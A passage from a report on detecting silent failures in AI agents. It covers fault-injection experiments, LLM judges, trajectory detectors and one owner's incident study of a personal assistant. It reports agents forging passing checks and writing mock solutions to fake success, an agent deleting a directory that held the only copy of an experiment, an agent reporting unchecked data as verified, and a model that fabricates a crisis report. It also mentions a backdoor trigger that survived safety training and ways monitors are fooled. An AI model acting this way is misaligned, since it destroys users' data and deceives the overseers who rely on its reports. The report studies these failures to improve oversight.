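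DELEGATE-52 simulates a user who never looks at the document between edits. Someone who reads each version can ask for corrections. But real documents are often longer, and GPT-5.4's final score fell to 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens.

### Why a general-purpose judge did poorly

Writing a comparison program for each of 52 domains is laborious, so the researchers tested whether a language model could do the comparison instead. They asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely the meanings matched in 9,851 pairs of original and final documents. The rank correlation between its ratings and the programs' scores was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

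Part of that agreement came from easy cases, such as documents that had lost half their length. Among pairs of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.47, hardly better than the roughly 0.40 for simple measures of text overlap. The model tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked like the originals. Confident closing messages similarly misled the judges in Advani's study.

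The experiment measures how well the model agrees with the researchers' own programs, so when they disagree, the program could be wrong. But the programs, unlike the model, had passed a test in which a program's score had to fall at least in proportion when the researchers removed parts of a document.

### Checking an agent's records

Operators of agents can use several of these methods without a language model as judge. The easiest is to check that the agent hasn't changed anything it had no reason to touch. A program computes a checksum for every field of the customer's records before a run, and afterwards lists the fields that changed. If the traveller asks for a new flight date and a bag, the list should contain the date, the bag and perhaps the price, so a changed passport number would stand out.

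To find the missing bag, a separate program or model can list the expected changes before the agent starts, working from her request rather than the agent's plan. A model may misread the request, but listing the changes is a smaller task than judging a whole trajectory.

Some tasks also have totals that must not change. Sorting a ledger leaves its sum and number of entries unchanged, and moving passengers from one flight to another leaves the total number of passengers the same. Like the column sums, checks of these totals miss errors that balance out, such as two swapped amounts.

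An airline could also scrub its bookings by running a program each night that compares the changes customers requested that day with the current records. If the agent left out the bag on the 1st, the airline would know by the 2nd, ten days before the traveller reached the check-in desk. The comparison would also catch a booking that was right when the agent finished but that another program overwrote an hour later, which a check at the end of the run would miss.

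## Whether agents notice faults planted in their tools

The airline could rely less on a nightly comparison if the agent noticed its own failures. An agent reads every result its tools return, so it could in principle spot a price that makes no sense or a passenger missing from a list. Researchers can test how often an agent notices such errors by breaking a tool on purpose and recording what it does next.

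Engineers have long used this method, fault injection, on computer hardware, as in the bit-flipping experiments on AI chips. Cloud operators use it on live services, which they call chaos engineering. They cause controlled failures, such as shutting down a server, to find weaknesses before their customers do. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, points out that these tests measure only recovery, because ordinary software has no awareness to measure. A service passes if, for example, a backup server takes over and customers' requests still get through. An agent comments on its work as it goes, so an experimenter can measure separately whether it noticed a fault and whether it recovered. Operators can also plant faults to test their monitors, as the next section describes.

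### Four planted faults

Kraishan took 24 tasks from an existing benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for storing files, trading shares, booking travel and similar work. Software between the agent and its tools planted at most one fault per trial, usually within the first few calls. The six models came from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with one version that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't. Every model attempted every task twice with each of four faults and twice with none, which makes 1,440 trials. The two Claude models also repeated the set with an extra instruction, which added 480 trials. In 226 of the 1,920 trials the planned fault never took effect, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and Kraishan excluded them.

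A language model then used each tool result and the agent's next message to judge whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model wasn't told which trials contained a fault. Its labels matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timed out, with an error message | 91.6% | 59.6% |
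| Was no longer available, with an error message | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected the call because a parameter had a new name | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |

The combined rate for the three overt faults is 91.3%. To produce the wrong values, the software shifted a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, and left the underlying records correct. In 39% of the trials with wrong values, the agent used the value or reported it as if it were correct. The estimate of 58.8% is imprecise because there were only 24 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 71%.

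No agent could have noticed every wrong value. An agent can know that a fuel reading above the tank's capacity is wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high may contradict nothing in the conversation.

### What the fault-free trials reveal

The 26.8% in the last row comes from the 306 fault-free trials in which the tool call succeeded. In the other 78, the tool returned a real error, such as a failed login, and agents correctly treated about 90% of those as problems.

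Agents complained about 58.8% of the wrong values, but they also complained about 26.8% of the correct results, so some of their complaints about wrong values were probably coincidence. If an agent complains at random about 26.8% of all results and also recognizes a share d of the wrong ones, then d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, and d is about 44%. The same correction lowers the figure for announced faults only from 91% to 88%.

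The baseline also determines how useful a complaint is to an operator. Suppose 1 tool result in 100 is silently wrong. Among 1,000 results, agents would complain about 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 265 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 2% of the complaints would concern a real fault. The judge's mistakes may account for some of the 26.8% baseline, but even a 5% baseline would produce at least eight false complaints for each correct one.

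### Reasoning models and an instruction to check

More deliberation did not help agents notice faults. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same task and fault, in 450 pairs. The reasoning models treated the tool's result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, yet they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was clearest for the Qwen models, at 16.6 points, and smaller and less certain for the other two families.

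These two findings are consistent if the reasoning models noticed some faults without mentioning them. Kraishan counts a problem as unnoticed if the agent didn't write about it. A model that reasons in private before acting may be more likely to notice a problem without writing about it, so the study can't show that reasoning models are less observant. Three pairs of models, none among the strongest of 2026, are also a small sample to generalize from.

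Telling the models to check every result made no clear difference either. In the extra 480 trials, the prompt told the two Claude models to check briefly after each tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for one model and 2.5 for the other, which could easily be chance, and detection of silent faults fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. An earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, found that a short warning about faulty tools did help, but their models judged a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer task.

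### Two good runs often end differently

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated files, accounts and bookings with the state after a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time, because a model samples its words at random and may take different steps each time. Runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, a difference of about three points, which is within the normal variation. Only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery.

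The drop of about three points could still be a real effect. An experiment needs about 3,400 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 63.3% to 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Kraishan had 374 runs with wrong values. ToolMaze, another experiment that Kraishan cites, found that silent faults reduced recovery the most. The final state also excludes what the agent told the user. If a customer asks for her account balance and the tool returns a wrong number, the agent passes it on and no record changes. The nightly comparison of bookings would miss that failure too.

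An agent's results vary from run to run, which limits every test that compares runs. An operator who runs each task twice and investigates every difference would investigate 37% of ordinary pairs of runs. The rate ranges from 16% for the Claude model without extended reasoning to 58% for three of the other models. An engineer who replays a customer's complaint on the previous version of the agent also learns little from one changed result, so she needs to replay it many times on each version.

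Kraishan required every field to match, so the 37% probably includes harmless differences, such as two wordings of the same support ticket. An operator can avoid counting these by comparing only the fields relevant to the customer's request. Comparing each run with a known correct result, as tau2-bench does, avoids the problem altogether, since two runs can differ and both pass.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

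Wang and colleagues looked instead for contradictions that no researcher had planted, using the 95 failed runs from the first section. In 72% of the runs, a contradiction appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those (60 runs) no agent acted on it.

In 41 of the 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to some kind of trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same trouble came back in another form.

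Claude, the language model that annotated the runs, made all these judgements. Apart from the text search for content-filter shutdowns, Wang and colleagues report two checks on its work. A program confirmed that every record followed the written protocol. For 88 of the runs, human annotators in an earlier project had also marked the step that decided the failure. Claude's starting point for the error was within one step of theirs in 52 runs. Of all 88, it was earlier in 37 and later in 11.

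None of these checks covers the 72% or the 88%, and the study doesn't report how often a human reader would agree with Claude about the evidence. Claude also knew that every run had failed, which makes it easier to see an ambiguous message as a missed warning. The pattern is plausible, but a human needs to check the exact percentages.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with human labels, supports part of it. The study collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent later acknowledged it. The agent never did in 38.5% of the runs with a marked mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

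In software repair and in terminal work, agents that noticed their first mistake solved the task about as often as agents that didn't. Kraishan also found nearly equal recovery rates, 55.6% and 55.7%, although noticing was weakly associated with recovery when Kraishan compared similar faults. The working environment seems to matter more. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases and still solved 72% of the tasks, probably because failing tests pointed them to the error. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues call these comparisons directional, and their paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for some results.

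### Detectors that read the trajectory

An operator can instead have a separate program read each finished trajectory and flag suspicious ones. Naagarajan and Streif argue that such a detector should have to beat rules that don't read the content. They tested several on SILENT-Bench, a set of runs they generated with the predecessor of tau2-bench. The main test uses 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that succeeded in only 64 of them. Their own detector measures how far the model's internal activations are from those in successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

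| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| How closely the text resembles successful runs | 0.55 |
| Verdict of a language model that read the transcript | 0.43 |

Counting steps identifies failed runs nearly as well as reading the activations, and far better than asking another model, which labeled 99% of the runs as failures. But the simple rules are fragile. Failed runs tend to be longer on airline tasks and slightly shorter on retail tasks, so a length rule tuned on one would mislead on the other. The text detector scored 0.81 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages and 0.55 when a local open model did.

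All these scores include failures in which a tool returned an error. When Naagarajan and Streif removed those runs, the activations scored 0.62, with a confidence interval that almost reached chance. A version that combined three signals caught 63% of all failures but also flagged 10% of good runs, so most of its alarms would be false at realistic failure rates. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

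Other detectors try to identify the step where a run went wrong. A rule that ignores the content of the run can score well on this task because of how failures are labelled. On three sets of runs by Llama models, always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. In 89% of the failures in the main test, the agent stopped too early and no single step had made the goal unreachable, so the convention is to label the point where it gave up. On failures where a replay could confirm the faulty step, the best rule that ignores content did no better than a random guess.

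Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem because the mistakes their annotators marked are spread throughout the runs. They gave six large models 1,423 of the runs and asked each to identify the first mistake. The best judge named the exact step in 27% of the flawed software runs and 32% of the flawed terminal runs. On the biology runs, which were much shorter, the best judge reached 63%.

Deciding only whether a run contains a mistake is easier, but the judges still raised many false alarms. The table shows two of the six judges, with false alarm rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

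| | Software (306 of 600 runs had a mistake) | Terminal (541 of 721) | Biology (38 of 102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, mistakes caught | 82% | 98% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5, false alarms on good runs | 55% | 80% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mistakes caught | 32% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, false alarms on good runs | 17% | 51% | 0% |

Rahman and colleagues summarize each judge with F1, a score that combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that are right. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 on software runs, 69.9%. A judge that called every run flawed, without reading any, would score 67.5%, more than the other five models achieved. On terminal runs the same rule would score 85.7%, and the best judge scored 88.2%. The judges clearly beat this baseline only in biology, where most runs were good. Newer models may do better, but their scores will need the same comparison.

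Training on labelled mistakes may help more than model size. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their annotations and had it choose the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks. Choosing among attempts is easier than monitoring live work, where there is usually one attempt and the monitor must decide whether to raise an alarm.

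### Successes that agents faked

Rahman and colleagues also had two models audit every run for harmful actions, including runs that had passed their tests. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. Both judges were Gemini models, so they may have missed some of the same cases. A simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions the main judge flagged.

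The audit also found agents that faked success by writing placeholder or mock solutions, simulating a finished run, or forging a passing check. Rahman and colleagues saw this mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic test to expose it. They give no count, so their study can't show how common it is.

Forged test results and log files are harder to detect than the false refund announcements in Advani's study. Those agents announced refunds that the database did not record, so a program could catch the false claims by reading the database. An agent that commits forgery writes the record that the program would read. A test result or log file is therefore good evidence only if the agent could not have written it. In practice, this means that the operator runs the test separately, after the agent has finished and lost its access.

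## Eight weeks of silent failures in one working agent system

A test that the agent can't modify may still pass without checking anything. In one personal assistant built from language models, 67 automated checks ran empty code and passed every time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes them in a study of 22 silent incidents in that assistant. These incidents occurred naturally, whereas the failures in the previous section were planted, so Wu could also record how long they stayed hidden and who noticed them.

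The assistant runs on a single Mac and has been in constant use since early March 2026. It connects language models to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, and exchanges messages with Wu, its owner and operator, on WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect papers and news, maintain roughly 1,100 notes and send digests that the models write. Wu builds the system with help from Claude, but the assistant itself runs on other models, mainly Qwen.

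By 11 June the assistant had 4,286 unit tests of small pieces of code and 827 checks of whether the running system matched its written rules. Wu (2026) reported on the site DEV Community that in early April there were 692 tests and 36 checks. Notifications failed for three days because the scheduled jobs had not loaded the owner's phone number and used a placeholder, yet all the tests passed. The system therefore had far fewer tests and checks during the April incidents than the June totals suggest.

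The study covers incidents between 9 April and 2 June that reached the running system, went unnoticed for a time while every automatic indicator looked normal, and later received a full written analysis.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the development computer | 1 | A text tool on the Mac aborted on an invalid character and stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
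| The code relies on a false assumption about the running system | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| A layer swallows an error or removes its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| The system turns errors or stray text into false content | 4 | A report on a "platform crisis" that never happened |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | 8 | Nobody added a new daily job to the schedule |

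### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

The crisis report began in a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes.

1. Text from the web contained a malformed character. The program that was writing a request to a language model crashed on it and left the request incomplete.
2. The server rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging function wrote its messages to the channel that the next program read as data, so the error messages were stored where summaries of the notes belonged.
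4. Another model call, with instructions to find connections among the summaries, received the error messages. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", after the website where developers share AI models.
5. The assistant sent this to its owner as a routine digest.

Every test passed. Wu made four repairs. The most important was a single operator that sends the log messages to a separate error channel, which breaks the chain at step 3.

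Kraishan's experiment showed that models usually recognize an error message when a tool returns one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern from experiments with broken tools. Between 6% and 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. This rose to as much as 38% when the tool returned partial data, but when the tool refused outright, the agent mostly reported the failure. In Wu's case the error message was explicit, but it arrived under the heading of notes, and nothing indicated to the model that a step had failed.

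### Checks that could not fail

The program that runs the assistant's checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program found nothing. Each time, it ran empty code, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass.

Wu writes that this went on for months, but many of the checks must have been dead for less time. Only 36 checks existed on 9 April, so at least 31 of the 67 were newer and could have been dead for at most nine weeks when the study closed on 11 June. The owner still saw a growing number of meaningless passes.

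A practice that Wu calls sabotage validation exposed the empty checks. Whoever adds a check has to deliberately break the rule it protects, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the change. One such violation produced no failure, and the search for the reason led to the 67. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found only their own copy of it. Other tests passed for the wrong reason because their sample data repeated the programmer's mistaken assumption.

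For a later monitor, an automatic test switches off one detection rule at a time and checks that the monitor then misses the old failure that rule guards against. If the monitor still catches the failure, the rule was not responsible for catching it, and the software build stops.

Wu does not say how long it takes to break a rule, watch whether the check catches it, and undo the damage. If it took ten minutes per check, testing all 827 would take about 138 hours, for an assistant that has only one user. An operator with less time could start with the checks whose silent failure would do the most harm.

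Failures planted for testing can also contaminate the records. Tests of the later monitor ran on the live machine and added about three fake failures a day to its real history for roughly two months.

### How long the failures stayed hidden

Wu reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved its notes on a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file OpenClaw reserves for its own instructions. If the file contains any text, OpenClaw instructs the model to answer with a short acknowledgement code when nothing needs attention. The system removes this code from outgoing messages, so the owner received no replies.

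The range omits at least one shorter case, in which the program that passes messages between the assistant and its owner was down for nine hours and three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked the emergency channel, another program logged a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking.

In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied the scheduled job access to the disk. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal during the investigation. Six explanations proved wrong before the cause was found in the operating system's log. The investigation lasted several weeks, so the failure went unnoticed for only part of the 60 days.

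According to Wu, faults in ordinary code were found quickly because a test or the next run exposed them. The failures that went unnoticed longest were in places where no tests run, such as the schedule and the operating system's permissions. But the assistant had been running for only about 14 weeks by 11 June, so the study could not include a failure that takes six months to notice.

### What the owner noticed

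About 70% of the failures were found by a person looking at the assistant's output as a user would. Wu set aside half an hour a week for this, with no programming allowed. Unit tests found almost none because the study included only incidents, and a failure that a test caught never became one.

The 70% figure covers only failures that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many a typical user would notice. Wu built the assistant, knew what it should deliver and read its messages every day, whereas the ChatGPT users in Potts and Sudhof's study rarely objected to failed answers.

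*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) offers a rough comparison. People reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Immature monitoring may explain part of that gap, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The study also counts obvious failures, which Wu left out, so a lower share than Wu's is expected.

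In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), Wu labelled 24 incidents, including the original 22, by whether a program reading the assistant's messages could have seen the failure. Such a program could have seen it in three cases and partly seen it in five. The other 16 left no wrong text to read. If the owner found about 15 of the original 22, they must have found at least seven of them by some means other than reading a false statement.

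In many of the failures, the owner probably noticed that something had not arrived, such as the analysis from a new daily job that missed two evenings in a row. A simple program could detect missing messages by checking a list of expected messages and their times. It would need no language model, and the list would come from outside the job that might fail.

### What the checks could have prevented

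Wu examined whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. None could have, though two might have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, no check covered that kind of problem. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would be at least half effective at blocking a repeat in 13 of the 15, and concluded that audits prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones.

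The zero is almost entirely a result of how the incidents were selected, because an incident that the checks had caught would not have been silent. The 13 out of 15 is more informative, but it is the operators' judgement about future failures, not a count of failures that the checks stopped. Even if treated as a sample, it is compatible with a true share from about 60% to 98%.

Wu also reports that two days after a missing line of code was fixed in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight others. Wu turned the lessons from some failures into automatic scans of the whole codebase. No repeats of those failures had been recorded by June, but some of the scans were only a few weeks old.

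### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu identifies three causes in nearly every incident. The trigger is the outside event that starts the failure, the amplifier is a design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it. For the crisis report, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the logging function that wrote into the data. The concealer is less clear, but the best candidate is that nothing compared the digest with the notes.

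In Reason's terms, amplifiers and concealers are both latent conditions. Wu's advice is also similar to Reason's. Wu considers a repair cosmetic if it removes only the trigger, because there will always be another malformed character, whereas the designer controls the amplifiers and concealers.

Treating the concealer separately helps with silent failures because an investigator then has to explain why nobody noticed the failure as well as why it occurred. At FirstEnergy, the concealer was the lack of any warning that its alarm program had failed. In April, an automatic scan of the assistant found 51 commands that sent a notification and discarded any error. Repairing only the first one that failed would have left the other 50 still discarding errors.

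Wu's scheme has no counterpart to Reason's active failures, although some incidents began with one, such as forgetting to schedule a new job. It also covers only the design of the software, while Reason includes the organization behind it. Even a project with one owner has such an organization. Wu writes that an AI collaborator tends to match symptoms to plausible repairs quickly, and one chain of incidents consisted of five successive "fixes" to a problem that copying a single file would have solved. Reason would probably call that working arrangement a latent condition.

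### Is an error turned into prose a new kind of failure?

Wu calls the crisis report "fail-plausible", meaning the system turns an internal error into false output that is fluent and fits the context. Unlike a gray failure, which shows the observer no sign of trouble, a fail-plausible error gives the reader a false sign that the system is healthy. Wu believes this class of failure is specific to systems with language models and finds it in four incidents.

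One of the four weakens the claim because no model produced the faulty output. When a weekly review job failed to get an answer from its model, a conventional script printed leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that a model had written it. The result looked plausible for weeks.

Older systems also produced wrong output that looked normal. The Therac-25 displayed a correct prescription and "beam ready" before an overdose, and core 59 of a processor at Facebook returned a number that was 22% too large in one calculation. The worst case was the British Post Office's Horizon system. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts that Horizon reported false discrepancies, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices because auditors treated its figures as the truth. The paper lists Horizon among AI failures, but it was conventional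 accounting software.

Less is new here than Wu suggests. Horizon and core 59 produced wrong numbers where a number was expected, whereas the model in the crisis report generated a subject and an explanation that no other component had supplied. A conventional program that expects structured data will often stop when it receives "Bad JSON", which is an accidental check on its input. A language model accepts any text, so a designer who puts one in the middle of a pipeline removes that check and needs to replace it, for example by rejecting input that contains error codes.

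An invented statement can turn out to be useful. After the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history, the owner asked an unrelated question, and the model answered with instructions to change a disk-access setting. Weeks later, the backup investigation found that a missing permission of this kind had caused the 60-day failure. Wu still counts the answer as fabricated because the model had no grounds for it.

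### An attempt to automate the owner's reading

In the follow-up, Wu built a monitor for fail-plausible output. It uses five fixed rules to search each message for signs of known failures, such as error codes in a digest. If a rule matches, a language model judges the message and must quote it word for word to support its verdict. A program discards any quotation it can't find in the message.

| Test without the language model | Result |
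|---|---|
| Known false outputs caught | 6 of 6 |
| Good outputs wrongly flagged | 0 of 4 |
| New kinds of false output caught | 0 of 4 |

The rules caught the six known cases, as expected, because they were based on those cases. The four misses included an invented conference acceptance, which a search for known phrases could not find. The language model might catch it, but it normally runs only after a rule has fired, and no rule fires on such a message.

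In the live system, the monitor raised no alarms in 26 days of trial operation or in the following 12 days with its alarms switched on. Before those 12 days, Wu had set rules of analysis that prohibited presenting a period without alarms as success. With no alarms, the share of correct alarms is undefined. Planting a bad digest during those days could have shown whether the monitor was still working.

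There was reason to doubt the monitor, because it had ten silent failures of its own during development. In one, it received only the first 2,000 characters of an intact report and flagged the report as cut off. In another, the switch for turning on its alarms was not connected to anything. Human readers, audits and checks before activation uncovered most of these failures, and the monitor's normal operation uncovered none by itself.

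The monitor runs once a day, so it should find a known kind of false output within 24 hours. But it has not yet caught a live failure, so its actual detection time is unknown.

### How far other systems agree

All of these results come from one computer and one owner. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, and no independent person repeated the work. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted both papers. Wu discloses this and has published the reports and code, so outsiders can check the counts, although these leave out any incidents that nobody has discovered. The mechanisms are better supported than the percentages, because similar mechanisms appear elsewhere.

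The closest match is *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), which reports lessons from giving agents a memory. In one integration, the model rejected a setting in each request with an HTTP 400 error, which the harness suppressed. Every task stopped after a single model call, yet the run finished with a plausible log. In another, the code never wrote to the memory, so the agent worked with an empty store and no error appeared. The paper recommends requiring evidence of work, such as a minimum number of model calls per task and a memory that grows. Like Wu's empty checks, these runs looked normal because nobody had asked for that evidence, and none of them involved an invented story.

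Bajaj examined 36 AI incidents from court documents, regulators' files and other public sources, and found that 19 stayed silent until an audit, complaint or manual review revealed them. The sample is broader than Wu's, but it contains only failures that became public, so it can't show how common silent failures are.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, claims that in more than 100,000 interactions with working agents, the failing component always reported that it was fine. This agrees with Wu, but Liu works for a company and promotes a countermeasure he designed, so the claim needs independent support. Bugs also recur under identical conditions, so recurrence doesn't support Liu's argument that silent failures can't be implementation bugs. Wu traced the empty checks to a misnamed field and the crisis report to a misdirected log message, both ordinary defects that a programmer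 could repair.

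## Which detection practices carry over and where the analogy fails

Engineers have many ways of finding a defect such as a misnamed field, and a programmer can repair it once it is found. An agent that forgets a traveller's bag is harder to catch, because all the software around it may be working as designed. Older detection practices vary in how useful they are for agents, depending on what they assume about the system being tested.

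| Practice | Assumption | Do agents meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the monitor | A working monitor reacts to a planted fault, and a dead one stays dead until someone tests it | Yes, because monitors are mostly ordinary software | Carries over almost unchanged, but a planted case tests only its own kind of failure |
| User reports | People notice the harm and connect it with the system | Seldom, because users see a confident message and not the records | Good for explaining failures, poor for counting them |
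| Sampled review | A reviewer who reads the record recognizes an error | Partly, because the record is unusually complete but reviewers may always miss some kinds of error | Carries over, and gives the best estimate of the error rate where no automatic check exists |
| Inspection at intervals | A fault stays in place until someone repairs it | Yes for monitors, logs and permissions, no for an error confined to one run | Carries over for the permanent parts only |
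| Known-answer tests with quarantine | The tester knows the right answer, the test resembles real work, and the operator can remove the faulty unit | Partly, because live requests have no stored answer and every copy of a model has the same flaws | Tests carry over if the operator repeats each task; quarantine works for servers, but a faulty model needs a return to an earlier version |
| Voting | Different versions fail on different inputs | Often not, even when the models come from different developers | Disagreement is a useful alarm, agreement is weak evidence |
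| End-to-end checks | Someone can compare the final result with an independent statement of what it should be | Yes for bookings, payments and files, seldom for advice or free text | The strongest practice wherever a record exists |
| Fault injection | Planted faults resemble real ones, and behaviour without a fault is steady | Partly, because agents vary from run to run and also complain about correct results | Carries over with many repeats and fault-free runs for comparison |

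Operators will normally combine several of these practices, and the combination can be weaker than it looks. Suppose a nightly comparison of bookings misses 20% of an agent's errors and human reviewers miss 40%. If the misses were independent, 8% of errors would escape on runs that both cover. But if reviewers miss 90% of the errors that the comparison misses, perhaps because both work from the same garbled copy of the request, 18% escape. The value of a second check depends on its miss rate for the errors that the first one missed, as Wang and colleagues put it in their study of failed agent runs.

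### Right answers and intact records

Core 59 should have returned 156 for any user and any purpose, but an agent's work seldom has such a fixed answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts traditional software, where a failure is a violation of a written requirement, with language models, where the meaning of "failure" varies between applications and between the people affected. If an agent moves the traveller to a flight on the 12th that leaves at five in the morning, one customer will call that a success and another a failure. An estimate of a model's reliability is therefore valid only for the scoring rules used to produce it.

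Even the stored answers in a benchmark can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the predecessor of tau2-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. A company that builds its own known-answer tests has to check the answers as carefully as it checks the agent.

Checksums can also miss errors in an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues point out that a stored fact can be intact and still wrong, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means. If an agent notes that it has not checked a hotel's cancellation policy, and a later summary of its notes lists the policy as verified, every checksum on that summary will still match.

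Their remedy is to store each fact with its source, its date and how certain it is. Claude, the study's annotator, judged such records to be the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failed runs, mostly where an agent had invented something. Nobody re-ran the agents with this remedy in place, so whether it would have helped is untested. An agent could also still store a wrong fact from a genuine source, such as an outdated fare table.

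### A flaw in every copy

If a language model tends to forget the second of two requests, quarantining a copy doesn't help, because every copy has the same tendency. Alibaba's engineers could compare a suspect processor with healthy ones, but comparing copies of one model can reveal only a badly configured server, not a flaw the copies share. However, a test of one copy is evidence about all of them, and a repair reaches every user at once.

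Using several different models solves only part of the problem, as the experiments with coding agents showed. Dung and Mai expect a similar overlap in failures among AI safety methods. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. The comparison was theoretical and did not measure failure rates, but it supports their advice to prefer a somewhat weaker method that fails in different circumstances over a stronger one that fails in the same circumstances as the others.

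Giving the checkers different evidence may help more than giving the job to different models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used an information source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. A company with 10,000 correct payments a day would have 90 needless interruptions under the first rule and 740 under the second.

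Voting does work for some tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which language models completed a million-step task by splitting it into small parts, checking each part for errors and voting on it. This method requires parts that can be judged separately, which isn't possible when a customer wants a cheaper flight, the same seat and a refund of the difference.

### Test results that expire

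Tests of one certified valve are evidence about the next, but Pan and colleagues warned that changing an agent's model, prompt or tools can invalidate earlier evidence. Even changes that look harmless can do this. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded task instructions without altering their meaning, many of the 15 models did noticeably worse. Most of the models handled tool failures better than paraphrased instructions.

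The operator may not know that the model has changed. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to several model providers, includes cases in which this software substitutes a cheaper version of the model. The reply still arrives with the usual success code, and every standard health check passes. An operator who had tested only the more expensive version would have no sign that the test results no longer applied. Recording the exact model version with every run would help if the provider reports it truthfully, and running a few tasks with known answers each day would help if it doesn't.

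Agents that keep a memory are a harder case. Pan and colleagues want developers to treat every change that a self-improving system makes to itself and keeps as a new version that needs testing. If developers applied this strictly to an assistant that saves notes after each conversation, they would have to retest it every time. It might be more practical to test the agent with several typical memories, including cluttered and outdated ones, and accept approximate evidence.

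An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which a planted trigger made a model misbehave only when it appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

### Retries with lasting effects

Facebook's engineers could compute 1.1 to the power of 53 repeatedly and lose only a little time, but repeating an agent's action can do harm. Suppose the agent adds the traveller's bag, but the airline's confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, and the airline charges her for two bags.

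Conventional software avoids processing a request twice by using an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to the request so that the server can ignore repeats. Wang and colleagues explain that agents undermine this method because a language model writes the request anew and may word it differently, whereas a conventional program resends the same request. If the software derives the key from the request's content, a reworded request gets a new key and the server treats it as a new order.

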